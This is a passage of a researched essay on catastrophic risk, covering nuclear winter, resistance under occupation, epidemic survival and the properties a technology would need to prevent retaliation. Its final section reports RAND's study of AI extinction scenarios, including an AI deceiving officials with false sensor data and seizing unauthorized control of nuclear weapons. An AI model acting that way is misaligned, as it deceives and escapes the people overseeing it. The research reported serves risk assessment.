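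The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and how people would respond, and that it accumulates from one step to the next. If three steps of the calculation could each be wrong by a factor of two, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of eight. The committee also wanted researchers to focus more on the range of possible outcomes and less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

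In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State calculated that world corn production would fall by about 7 percent if roughly 5 million tons of soot entered the atmosphere, and by about 80 percent with 150 million tons. Switching to faster-maturing varieties would help, but would replace only a small part of the loss in the worst case.

People could also change what they eat. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term outcome depends heavily on such adaptation, including switching to foods that need less sunlight or warmth. It also calls for field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions, since there is little direct evidence of how well crops would grow. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* adds that nobody knows how much industry, energy and trade would survive to support these foods.

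Even a remote country that nobody attacked would lose much of what it normally imports. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for the best mix of hardy crops to feed New Zealand if all its trade stopped. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, so farmers would also need another way to run their tractors.

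## Does a country go on fighting after its army and territory are lost?

Survivors may have to rebuild under an occupying army. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in about five weeks in 1939, and Germany defeated France in about six in 1940. Both campaigns were close to single blows, because neither country had time to replace its losses. Yet many Poles and some French people went on fighting for years.

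A defeated country may still have legal authority, money and ships abroad, troops who escaped, and organized supporters at home. A government in exile can use its legal authority to control the rest. As long as other countries recognize it, its ministers can sign treaties, draw on the state's foreign bank accounts and command its ships and soldiers.

A country can lose assets it keeps abroad if the country holding them is defeated. Belgium had entrusted about 200 tons of gold to the Bank of France. After France fell, its collaborationist Vichy government handed the gold to Germany.

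### The Polish Underground State

Poland's constitution let the president name his own successor in wartime. Romania interned President Ignacy Mościcki when he fled there in September 1939, so he resigned in favor of a successor in Paris. Britain and France quickly recognized the new government, which moved to London in 1940.

General Michał Karaszewicz-Tokarzewski founded the first resistance organization inside Poland on September 27, 1939, the day before Warsaw surrendered. By 1940 the city had about 140 secret groups, according to *The Phenomenon of the Polish Underground State* (Utracka, 2019), and merging them took years.

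The government in exile kept in touch with Poland by radio and hundreds of couriers. It appointed a Delegate to run a secret civil administration and control the underground army's budget, and later gave him the rank of deputy prime minister. By early 1944 the Delegate had about 15,000 staff in 14 departments modeled on ministries and branches across 16 provinces. The main political parties sat in an underground council that served as a parliament.

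The underground courts tried informers, spies and people who blackmailed Jews in hiding. In the military courts, three judges met in secret, almost always without the accused. A death sentence required a unanimous vote and the army commander's approval. Underground courts considered about 5,000 cases and passed 3,000 to 3,500 death sentences, of which the resistance carried out about 2,500. A defendant who could not answer the charges had little protection against a mistake, and Polish authorities overturned some of the convictions after the war.

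Germany closed Poland's universities and ordinary secondary schools. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted Polish children to learn to count to 500 and write their names, and thought reading unnecessary. Thousands of teachers held secret classes instead. About 1.5 million children received some underground primary education by 1942, and by 1944 about 100,000 pupils were in secret secondary schools. Teachers often put prewar dates on the certificates, and Polish universities accepted them after the war. The classes preserved some of the skills the country would need to rebuild.

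The underground army, known from 1942 as the Home Army, had about 300,000 soldiers in 1944 by Utracka's count. *The Home Army Generation* (Nawrocki, 2022) reports that Tadeusz Bór-Komorowski, its last wartime commander in Warsaw, put the number at about 380,000. Karol Nawrocki, Poland's president since 2025, then headed the state institute that promotes the army's memory. Most of the soldiers had no modern weapon. Utracka reports that saboteurs blew up more than 700 trains between early 1941 and June 1944. By one estimate, they destroyed or seriously delayed an eighth of German transports to the Eastern Front. Polish agents supplied 43 percent of the reports that British intelligence received from continental Europe.

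A secret organization can survive arrests if each prisoner leads the police to few others. Let *m* be the average number of further members the police catch through each person they arrest. If *m* is below one, a single arrest leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − *m*)

arrests. At *m* = 0.5, the police catch two people, and at 0.9 they catch ten. Above one, the arrests can spread through the whole organization. Resistance groups keep *m* low by letting each member know only a few others, though this slows down orders. In 1943 the Germans arrested both the Delegate and the Home Army's commander, and successors took over both posts.

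### The Warsaw Rising

By the summer of 1944 the Red Army was nearing Warsaw. Soviet forces had already disarmed Home Army units and arrested their officers farther east, so the underground leaders wanted to free the capital themselves and be in place as its lawful government when the Soviets arrived. The rising began on August 1. For two months Polish officials worked openly in the districts the insurgents held, running a post office, police and radio stations.

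The leaders of the Warsaw Uprising had expected to fight for days, until the Red Army arrived, but it stopped on the far side of the Vistula. Historians still dispute how much German resistance and Stalin's wishes each contributed to the halt. For weeks Stalin also refused to let Allied supply planes land on Soviet airfields. The Home Army surrendered after 63 days. About 15,000 of its fighters and 150,000 to 200,000 civilians had died, and the Germans expelled the survivors and demolished much of what was left of the city.

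In March 1945 Soviet officials invited the remaining leaders of the Polish Underground State to talks and arrested them. In July Britain and the United States withdrew recognition from the Polish government-in-exile and recognized a communist-controlled government instead. The Underground State had lasted through more than five years of German occupation, but the Soviet army and the loss of its allies' support ended it.

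### Norway, France and the Baltic states

Norway's parliament gave the government broad emergency powers on April 9, 1940, the day Germany invaded. The king and ministers left for Britain in June and took control of about 1,000 merchant ships outside German reach. The ships were dispersed around the world, and their captains ignored orders from occupied Oslo to sail to ports that Germany could control. The ships' earnings paid for the government and its forces, so it relied less on British money than most exiled governments did. Norwegian tankers also carried a large share of Britain's oil. Norway lost roughly half the fleet and more than 3,000 sailors in the war.

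Two governments claimed to represent France. Its parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, who had already signed an armistice. Porch's *Resistance and Liberation* describes how Charles de Gaulle rejected the armistice and set out to restore French honor on the Allied side. De Gaulle was a little-known general whose legal claim was much weaker than those of the Norwegian and Polish governments in exile. Most French colonies and warships at first stayed loyal to Pétain's government at Vichy. The United States had an ambassador there until 1942 and recognized de Gaulle's government only in October 1944. When German troops tried to seize the fleet at Toulon in November 1942, French crews sank most of it, so neither side gained the ships.

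The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but the United States refused to recognize the annexation, and Baltic diplomats kept offices open in Washington for half a century, partly on money from frozen state accounts. At home, tens of thousands of partisans fought from the forests after 1944. In March 1949 the Soviets deported about 90,000 people from the three countries, including many of the farming families who fed the partisans, and by the mid-1950s only a few scattered fighters remained. *ROC(K) Solid Preparedness* (Fiala and Pettersson, 2020), an article on planning for resistance, includes an image of the wall of the former KGB headquarters in Vilnius, which bears the names of people who died in its basement.

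The diplomats did not shorten the occupation. But when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Baltic governments could claim to be restoring old states, and this shaped their laws on citizenship and property.

### When conquest pays

Occupied Europe produced a great deal for Germany despite local resistance movements. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay*, compared occupations by Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and others, and found that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling cooperation. Development makes this easier, because people in a modern economy depend on wages, rations and railways that an occupier can control. Liberman estimated that a conquered country is worth half as much as a committed ally, and considered that estimate conservative.

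In 1940, Germany demanded 400 million francs a day from France, far more than the occupation cost. According to Oosterlinck (2023), the rate fell to 300 million in May 1941 and rose to 500 million after German troops entered the Vichy zone. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, calculated France's total payments.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
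|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total equaled 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. The yearly shares are somewhat too high because official GDP missed a large black market, but they also leave out goods that the Germans seized. Germany set an exchange rate that overvalued its currency by at least 50 percent, which made French goods cheap for its army. Vichy raised the money through taxes, borrowing and newly created francs. In a later version of the study, Occhino and colleagues judged that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2008).

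Ordinary resistance would have had trouble making such an occupation unprofitable. Suppose a conquered economy produces 100 units a year, and the occupier takes 35 percent and spends 5 units on troops and police. It gains 30. If sabotage cuts output by a tenth and doubles the cost of control, the occupier still gains 21.5. At that output, the cost of control would have to rise more than sixfold from the original 5 units to wipe out the gain. In a country that produces only 20 units, the occupier takes 7, so spending 10 units on control means a loss.

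A government in exile does not prevent an occupier from exploiting the country either. Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands all had governments in London, yet Germany extracted resources from them at higher rates than from France, according to Liberman's figures, which Occhino and colleagues cite.

Liberman's cases come mostly from industrial countries whose conquerors were willing to use terror. In *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev doubted that Liberman's conclusion would hold in places like Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza.

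### Nationalists who collaborate

Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) argue in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* that nationalism can lead to collaboration as easily as to resistance, because political leaders attach it to their other goals. Many scholars expect nationalism to produce resistance, and the paper uses France as a hard test of that expectation because French nationalism was strong. Vichy collaborated despite opportunities to keep fighting in 1940.

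Vichy counterintelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942 and executed several dozen of them, according to Reviews in History. The officials responsible evidently thought they were defending France, even as their government paid for the German army. The early Resistance was small and divided, according to a Law & Liberty review of Robert Gildea's history.

France alone cannot show how often nationalism fails to produce resistance, and Poland is a strong counterexample. The difference may be partly due to what Germany offered each country. The Vichy government could hope for a place in a German-led Europe, while Germany had little use for a Polish government of any kind.

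Collaboration also includes officials just continuing to do their jobs. According to *Initial choices and conditions*, the Dutch government adopted guidelines in 1937–38 under which civil servants were to stay at their posts during a possible occupation as long as this helped the population more than the enemy. Their work maintained food and water supplies, but it also gave Germany a skilled administration with excellent population records. The Germans and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, and historians often give those records as one reason the share was so high.

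### Iraq and Afghanistan

American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. The occupation authority then disbanded the Iraqi army, which put several hundred thousand trained men out of work in a country full of unguarded weapons. The insurgents who fought the occupation had no recognized government abroad, and many of them also fought each other. They inflicted losses that helped bring about the American withdrawal in 2011, but Saddam Hussein's government never returned.

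The occupiers also had too few troops. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, estimated from past campaigns that controlling a hostile population can take about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. For Iraq's 25 million people, that ratio would have required 500,000. The American force peaked at about 170,000, though Iraqi police and soldiers added to this.

The Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001 and retook it in August 2021. Their leaders spent much of that time in Pakistan, where American ground troops could rarely follow. They appointed shadow governors and ran courts in the countryside, much as the Poles had, and some villagers preferred these courts to the government's, which were slow and corrupt. The Taliban returned to power without a foreign army to liberate them, but they needed a refuge and an enemy that could withdraw without endangering its own country.

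| Country | What survived abroad | What survived at home | How the occupation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Recognized government and armed forces | Secret army, courts and schools | Soviet army replaced the German one |
| Norway | King, government and merchant fleet | Secret army and civil resistance | German surrender |
| France | De Gaulle's movement and some colonies | Collaborating state and divided resistance | Allied invasion |
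| Baltic states | Diplomats and frozen assets | Partisans, until the 1950s | Soviet collapse |
| Iraq | No recognized government | Weapons and former soldiers | American withdrawal |
| Afghanistan | Taliban leaders and bases | Fighters, courts and shadow governors | American withdrawal |

### Preparing to be occupied

Poland had to improvise most of its underground after the invasion, but some countries near Russia now organize resistance in advance. Fiala, Smith and Löfberg (2020) argue in *Resistance Operating Concept (ROC)* that governments should authorize and organize resistance before an invasion, as one layer of national defense. The concept began in 2014 as an academic project at the American special operations command in Europe, according to a review by Farr (2020).

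Special Operations Command Europe's *Resistance Operating Concept (ROC)* (2019), a set of briefing slides, suggests that the underground and the auxiliary may matter more than guerrillas. The underground is the secret organization that plans and directs resistance, and the auxiliary consists of part-time helpers who hide people, carry messages and gather supplies. The slides also call a legal framework critical. Military Times' *Less door kicking, more resistance* (2021) reports that the concept encourages partner countries to create one in peacetime. A law passed beforehand, which France lacked in 1940, makes clear who may give orders after the capital falls.

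In September 2025 Small Wars Journal carried an article criticizing the concept for treating resilience mainly as something a country builds beforehand. Poland's experience supports the criticism, since its separate groups had to learn to work together under occupation. A government's peacetime membership lists could also fall into enemy hands.

The Nordic and Baltic countries include resistance in "total defense", which gives civil agencies, companies and households wartime tasks alongside the army. In late 2024 Sweden sent every household a booklet saying any report that resistance should stop is false. Latvia has made national defense a compulsory school subject, Lithuania has a strategy for preparing civilians to resist, and Norway has named 2026 its Total Defense Year.

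All of them would much rather stop an invasion at the border. In 2022 Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, said NATO's existing plans would let Russia overrun her country and then liberate it 180 days later. She thought little of Estonia would be left by then. NATO has since moved toward defending the Baltic states from the first day, and Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, which it expects to be fully ready in 2027.

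Estonia also keeps copies of important government databases in a "data embassy", a server room in Luxembourg with legal protections similar to those of an embassy. The copies include the land, population and business registers. An exiled government could use them to prove who was a citizen or owned a house, and perhaps to keep providing some services online. But an occupier could ignore the property titles and still use the original records, as Germany used the Dutch registers. If the system copies every change automatically, a cyberattack that corrupts the records in Tallinn might also corrupt those in Luxembourg, so Estonia also needs older copies that nobody can alter.

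### Allies, limits and time

Resistance can provide intelligence, sabotage, a legal claim and people ready to govern again. It is much less useful for immediate retaliation. The Polish underground, for example, took years to build its army. Resistance may still deter an attacker who wants to keep the territory. By Quinlivan's rule of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, holding the three Baltic states, with about six million people, could take 120,000.

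That threat means little to an attacker that needs nothing from the population. Even Germany, which murdered millions of Poles, wanted Polish labor, grain and railways, so it left people alive in places where they could organize. The Soviet Union restrained itself less in the Baltic countryside than the United States did in Afghanistan, and it destroyed the Baltic partisans within about a decade.

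Outside help mattered in almost every case, and the exiles could not choose who would provide it or when. Norway's government returned home after five years. Poland's stayed in London long after its allies had stopped recognizing it. In December 1990, its last president in exile handed over the prewar state insignia to Lech Wałęsa, Poland's newly elected president.

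## Why epidemics rarely kill every member of a population

A contagious disease can reach people an occupying army would never find, but even the worst epidemics on record left survivors. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates that influenza killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population in 1918, and that epidemics killed about 90 percent of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

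Disease seldom drives other species extinct either. It contributed to only 31 of 833 recorded extinctions of animals and plants since 1500. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024, *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*) think such counts are too low, because disease is hard to detect once a species is gone and often acts alongside other causes.

### How many people an epidemic misses

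Even a simple model leaves some people uninfected. It uses the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If *s* is the share of the population that never catches the disease, then

*s* = e^(−*R*₀(1 − *s*)).

The equation comes from counting exposures. If a share 1 − *s* of the population catches the disease and each case exposes *R*₀ people on average, the average person is exposed *R*₀(1 − *s*) times. If exposures are random, the chance that someone has none is *e* raised to the power −*R*₀(1 − *s*). This chance must equal *s*, the share that escapes infection, which is why *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) calls the equation a consistency condition.

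For *R*₀ = 2, the solution is about 0.2, since e^(−2 × 0.8) is also about 0.2. The share that escapes infection falls quickly as *R*₀ rises. Infected people may survive, so the table also gives the share left alive if the disease kills half or nine-tenths of those it infects.

| *R*₀ | Never infected | Alive if half of cases die | Alive if 90% of cases die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 28% |
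| 3 | 6% | 53% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 50% | 10% |

Luck protects large populations much better than small ones. If it spared only 0.7 percent of the world's 8 billion people, 56 million would survive, and even 0.005 percent would leave 400,000. On an island of 1,000 people, 0.7 percent would leave seven survivors, and 0.005 percent would probably leave none.

The model is well mixed, meaning that each infection reaches a randomly chosen member of the population. According to *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018), it also assumes that everyone is equally susceptible. Under those conditions, the final size of an epidemic depends only on *R*₀, not on whether every case infects about the same number of people or a few cases infect most of them.

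In real populations, more people usually escape infection than this. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) shows how to adjust the equation for people who are immune at the start. If *R*₀ is 3 and a third of the population is immune, about 47 percent never catch the disease, compared with 6 percent if nobody is immune. If two-thirds are immune, no large epidemic can occur.

People also change their behavior when they see others dying. If they halve their contacts from the start, *R*₀ falls from 3 to 1.5, and 42 percent escape infection. But they have to keep this up until the disease has gone, and they may react too late if infected people can spread it before they feel ill.

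### When hosts become scarce

An epidemic with an *R*₀ of 3 stops growing once two-thirds of the population has died or become immune, because each new case then infects fewer than one other person on average. Existing cases still infect some people as the epidemic declines, so only 6 percent of the population, rather than a third, escapes infection.

When deaths thin out a population, its members may meet and infect each other less often, which ecologists call density-dependent transmission. In the simplest models, a disease that spreads this way and infects only one species always dies out before its host, as De Castro and Bolker explain in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005). *Times from infection to disease induced death and their influence* proves a similar result for diseases with a latent period and any length of illness, but adds that a very infectious disease can still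 cause a drastic decline.

This protection may be weaker for people than for many animals, because someone in a small town may have about as many close contacts as someone in a large city. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reports that blood-test data for a range of human infections are at least partly consistent with an *R*₀ that does not change with population size.

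The difference matters most for a disease that usually kills. Suppose *R*₀ is 2, the disease kills 90 percent of those it infects, and the survivors keep meeting as many people as before. The share that never catches it falls from 20 percent to about 0.7 percent, and the share left alive falls from 28 to 11 percent. If every infected person dies, nobody becomes immune, and the population in the model falls to zero.

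That last result holds only if survivors keep mixing across the whole population at the old rate, however few are left. This might describe one herd or one crowded island, but it hardly describes people on several continents after transport has stopped.

Tasmanian devils suffer from a contagious cancer that spreads when they bite one another, often during mating, so infection may not slow much as their numbers fall. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* warned that the cancer might therefore wipe them out, but also said that no disease confined to one host was known to have driven that host extinct. McCallum and colleagues report that devils have since evolved rapidly in genes linked to disease resistance.

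### Myxomatosis in Australian rabbits

European rabbits, which settlers brought to Australia in the 1800s, became a major pest there. In 1950 the country introduced myxoma virus, which causes a mild disease in its natural South American host but a deadly one, myxomatosis, in European rabbits. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected, and the disease spread across their entire Australian range within five years.

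*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the disease cut rabbit numbers by more than 90 percent. If every rabbit had caught the original strain, only one in 500 would have survived.

Less lethal strains of the myxoma virus soon became dominant. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that the strains dominant within two years killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits, and a rabbit that lives longer gives them more time to pick it up. Rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains, so those did not become dominant. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes a similar outcome in Europe, where a different strain spread from France.

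The rabbits also became more resistant. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues exposed wild rabbits to the same test strain after successive yearly outbreaks, and fewer died each time.

However, diseases do not always become milder. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* examined viruses collected in the 1990s and found that some killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. The paper interprets this as the virus adapting to more resistant wild rabbits. Evolution also may not make a disease milder if the disease has already spread by the time its victims die, because their deaths then do little to limit its spread.

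These changes would come too late to reduce the harm from a single blow. Two years is fast for evolution, and rabbits can breed within months of birth, while a human generation takes about 25 years. People would have only the resistance that some of them already had. Still, a few resistant or unexposed survivors can be enough for a population to recover. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* found that simulated populations adapted in time more often under an epidemic than under a constant stress on every individual, because the epidemic missed some individuals.

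### Islands that kept influenza out

Isolation can protect people who have no resistance. In November 1918 a ship from New Zealand brought influenza to Western Samoa, now the country of Samoa, which lost 19 to 22 percent of its population. American Samoa, a short voyage away, began quarantining arriving passengers and crew for five days. Influenza did not reach it until 1920, and the authorities then recorded no deaths from it among the territory's roughly 8,000 people. At Western Samoa's death rate, about 1,600 of them would have died.

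McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared places in the region.

| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
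| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 190–220 |

Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who seemed healthy, some of whom were evidently carrying the disease. Quarantine cannot explain all the differences in the table, since New Zealand had no quarantine and lost a far smaller share of its people than Fiji or Tahiti. Poverty, crowding and earlier immunity may also have mattered. Western Samoa was short of food and medical help. The influenza virus may have become milder before it reached the places that were infected late.

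According to *Back to the Future*, most countries that tried maritime quarantine in 1918 failed because they started too late or let in people without symptoms. Remoteness alone did not protect Alaska. People there knew about the threat in early October, but influenza was spreading by the end of the month. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* reports that the first death in Cape Nome came after a health officer lifted a ship's quarantine early because nobody on board looked ill.

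Several imperfect refuges can be much safer than one. Suppose an island receives 50 ships a year and each ship has a 2 percent chance of bringing the disease through quarantine. The island then has a 36 percent chance of staying free of the disease for a year. With ten such islands and independent risks, the chance that at least one stays free is about 99 percent.

But islands often share suppliers, so they can lose their protection together. New Caledonia escaped influenza until 1921 because Australia quarantined ships bound for the island before they left. If Australia had been careless, influenza could have reached New Caledonia and other places that relied on ships from Australia. Refuges today also have to deal with air travel, and an island can keep an epidemic out more easily than it can do without imports until the epidemic ends.

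### When disease does cause extinction

De Castro and Bolker reviewed the ways a disease can eliminate its host and compared them with field studies. The most common explanations in those studies were a small starting population and a reservoir, meaning another species or a place where the disease persists. A reservoir keeps infecting the last members of a vulnerable species after they are too scarce to sustain an epidemic themselves. Transmission that does not fall as the population thins out can have the same effect.

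Small populations face further dangers after the disease passes. A few dozen survivors might all be the same sex or live too far apart to find mates, and a storm or a bad season could kill them all.

The two native rat species of Christmas Island, an isolated 135-square-kilometer island in the Indian Ocean, had several of these disadvantages. Visitors described the rats as abundant in 1887. Black rats probably arrived by ship in 1899, and both native species were extinct by about 1908. Shortly before they died out, people saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths. The parasitologist Herbert Durham suspected trypanosomes, single-celled parasites that the black rats' fleas could have carried.

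A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues tested 21 museum specimens for *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island* (2008). They found trypanosome DNA in six of the 18 rats collected after black rats arrived and in none of the three collected before. This supports Durham's theory, but not strongly. If the parasite had been equally common before 1899, there would still have been about a 30 percent chance that all three earlier rats tested negative. Those three were also all from one of the two native species, and the researchers fully confirmed only three of the six positive results in a second laboratory.

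Black rats might instead have eaten the native rats or their food. Wyatt and colleagues doubt this because black rats live alongside another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands. They also note that Christmas Island's native shrew, which rat trypanosomes probably could not infect, still survived in 1985. Disease is a plausible explanation for the native rats' extinction, and black rats, which usually survive the infection, would have been the reservoir.

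The largest known losses to disease are among amphibians. Chytridiomycosis, a skin disease caused by chytrid fungi, spread around the world through trade. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) linked it to declines in at least 501 species, about 6.5 percent of all known amphibian species, in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*. They classed 90 of these species as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild and another 124 as having declined by more than 90 percent. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify the first of the fungi until 1998.

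The fungus lives in water and in species that tolerate it, so it does not disappear when a vulnerable species becomes rare. The mountain chicken, a large frog, lost more than 85 percent of its population on Dominica in under 18 months. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* tracked the frogs before, during and after the outbreak, so the evidence for this decline is unusually good.

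The evidence is weaker for most of the 501 amphibian species. Lambert and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the count from the published data and found that more than half the species moved to a different category of evidence, many of them down to expert opinion alone. According to the original study, only 23 species had robust surveys from before and after a decline, and Lambert's team could not clearly confirm such surveys for most of the 23. The critics agreed that the disease had harmed amphibians but objected that nobody could tell which species it had affected, or how many.

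In their *Response to Comment* (2020), Scheele, Garner and colleagues called this assessment narrow and stood by their figure of "at least 501". An earlier paper, Heard, Smith and Ripp's *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (2011), found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14 percent of the threatened or extinct species thought to be at risk from it. The exact total is therefore doubtful, but there is good evidence that a disease with a reservoir can destroy whole populations.

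Even by the higher count, more than four-fifths of the affected species survived. Declines were less severe in species spread over large areas and a wide range of altitudes, perhaps because some of their habitat did not suit the fungus. In Hawaii, at least 12 kinds of native land bird disappeared around 1900, about when avian malaria first appeared. Several surviving species now live only on mountains too cold for malaria to spread.

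Humans are far more numerous and widespread than any of these animals. But many human diseases have animal reservoirs, so an infection could return after dying out among people.

### How far the natural record reaches

In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and he knows of no credible work describing how one could be. He thinks disease could still contribute to extinction alongside other disasters, such as the loss of food after a nuclear war.

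The record of natural epidemics is weaker evidence about a deliberately engineered agent, because nothing like it may have existed before. Protections such as distance and quarantine should help against anything that travels with people, but it is harder to know how many people would be resistant to something new. The record also includes few epidemics in a world as connected as today's.

Experts have no past cases from which to estimate the risk that an engineered agent will cause human extinction, so their estimates differ enormously. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that such an extinction was extremely unlikely, but did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at about 1 in 30 over the next century, although his figure also includes permanent collapse.

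In December 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made such an organism. *Extinction of the human species* reports that the group warned of widespread lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale". If they are right, past epidemics are a poor guide, because mirror bacteria would also threaten the crops and livestock that survivors need.

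The proposal would stop the work before anyone knows how serious the danger is, because an experiment to find out might itself be unsafe. Scientists and policy specialists discussed it further at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. They broadly supported not creating mirror bacteria but disagreed about how much earlier-stage research to restrict, because individual mirror-image molecules may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce by themselves.

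## What properties a technology would need to leave no capacity to retaliate or recover

A technology that left no capacity to retaliate or recover would need several properties at once, because each defense has to be overcome in a different way. A disease that killed almost everyone on land would do nothing in its first hour to stop a missile submarine from firing. A cyberattack that cut the submarine's link to its commanders might stop it from firing, but would leave nearly everyone alive.

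### Eight properties

To defeat dispersal, an attack needs reach. It has to arrive everywhere the victim keeps something that could retaliate or help rebuild.

To defeat hardening, a technology would need an effect that works regardless of protection. A bomb has to break a bunker's concrete, but malicious software can enter through the communication lines, and staff can carry in a disease. Neither gets in if the crew has already disconnected the lines and locked the doors.

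Concealment offers no protection against an attack that needs no target list because it spreads from victim to victim, covers a whole area or searches for targets on its own. Redundancy fails if different systems share a weakness, such as a single command network for silos, submarines and bombers.

To overcome warning systems and delegated command, an attack must be fast enough to disable every crew before that crew learns of the attack and fires. An attack that disables 99 percent of a country's forces in a minute but takes six hours to disable the rest gives the remaining crews up to six hours to retaliate. If crews already have permission to fire, the attacker cannot gain time by killing their leaders.

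To prevent recovery, a technology would have to cause damage that outlasts the survivors' supplies or keeps recurring. If the survivors have food for a year and the damage lasts a month, they will probably rebuild.

The attacker must also be immune to its own weapon and confident that the weapon will work, even though nobody can run a full trial of an attack on a whole country. A weapon that works 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so the attacker would need about 300 straight successes for good evidence that its weapon works more often than that.

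Some of these properties conflict with each other. A weapon that spreads by itself and affects everyone, for example, will probably reach the attacker's own people.

### Four kinds of technology

The table shows how four broad classes of technology rate on the eight properties as of late 2026. The ratings are rough judgments, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Property | Nuclear counterforce | Network disruption | Contagion | Self-directed machines |
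|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Works despite protection | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Needs no target list | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Shared weakness | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Speed | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Persistence | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Attacker is immune | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Confidence without a full test | No | No | No | No |

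Nuclear missiles can reach any point on Earth, but the attacker has to know where to aim them. Submarines and mobile launchers are therefore the main obstacle to nuclear counterforce, and the attacker needs a different way to find each.

Network disruption is the fastest of the four, but its effects mostly do not persist. Engineers can reinstall software and run some equipment by hand, unless the attack also destroys machinery that is slow to replace.

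A contagious pathogen needs no target list, but it spreads far too slowly to stop retaliation, and it endangers the attacker. It would also be hard for the attacker to be confident that it would work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making one to building with Legos without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse.

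Self-directed machines lack reach because there are too few of them, and they lack persistence because people still have to power and repair them. They could gain reach quickly if companies sell large numbers of robots for ordinary work. RAND researchers warn that millions of robots might then be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But if one update could turn all those robots against people, another might disable them all, so the attacker would also be vulnerable to a common-cause failure.

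New technology can strengthen the defenses too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which lets junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. These four uses closely match redundancy, concealment, hardening and delegated command.

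### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most systematic test of whether AI could supply these properties is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

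The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive officials with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could gain unauthorized control of the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND thought strict safeguards ruled this out "at present" but that the situation could change.

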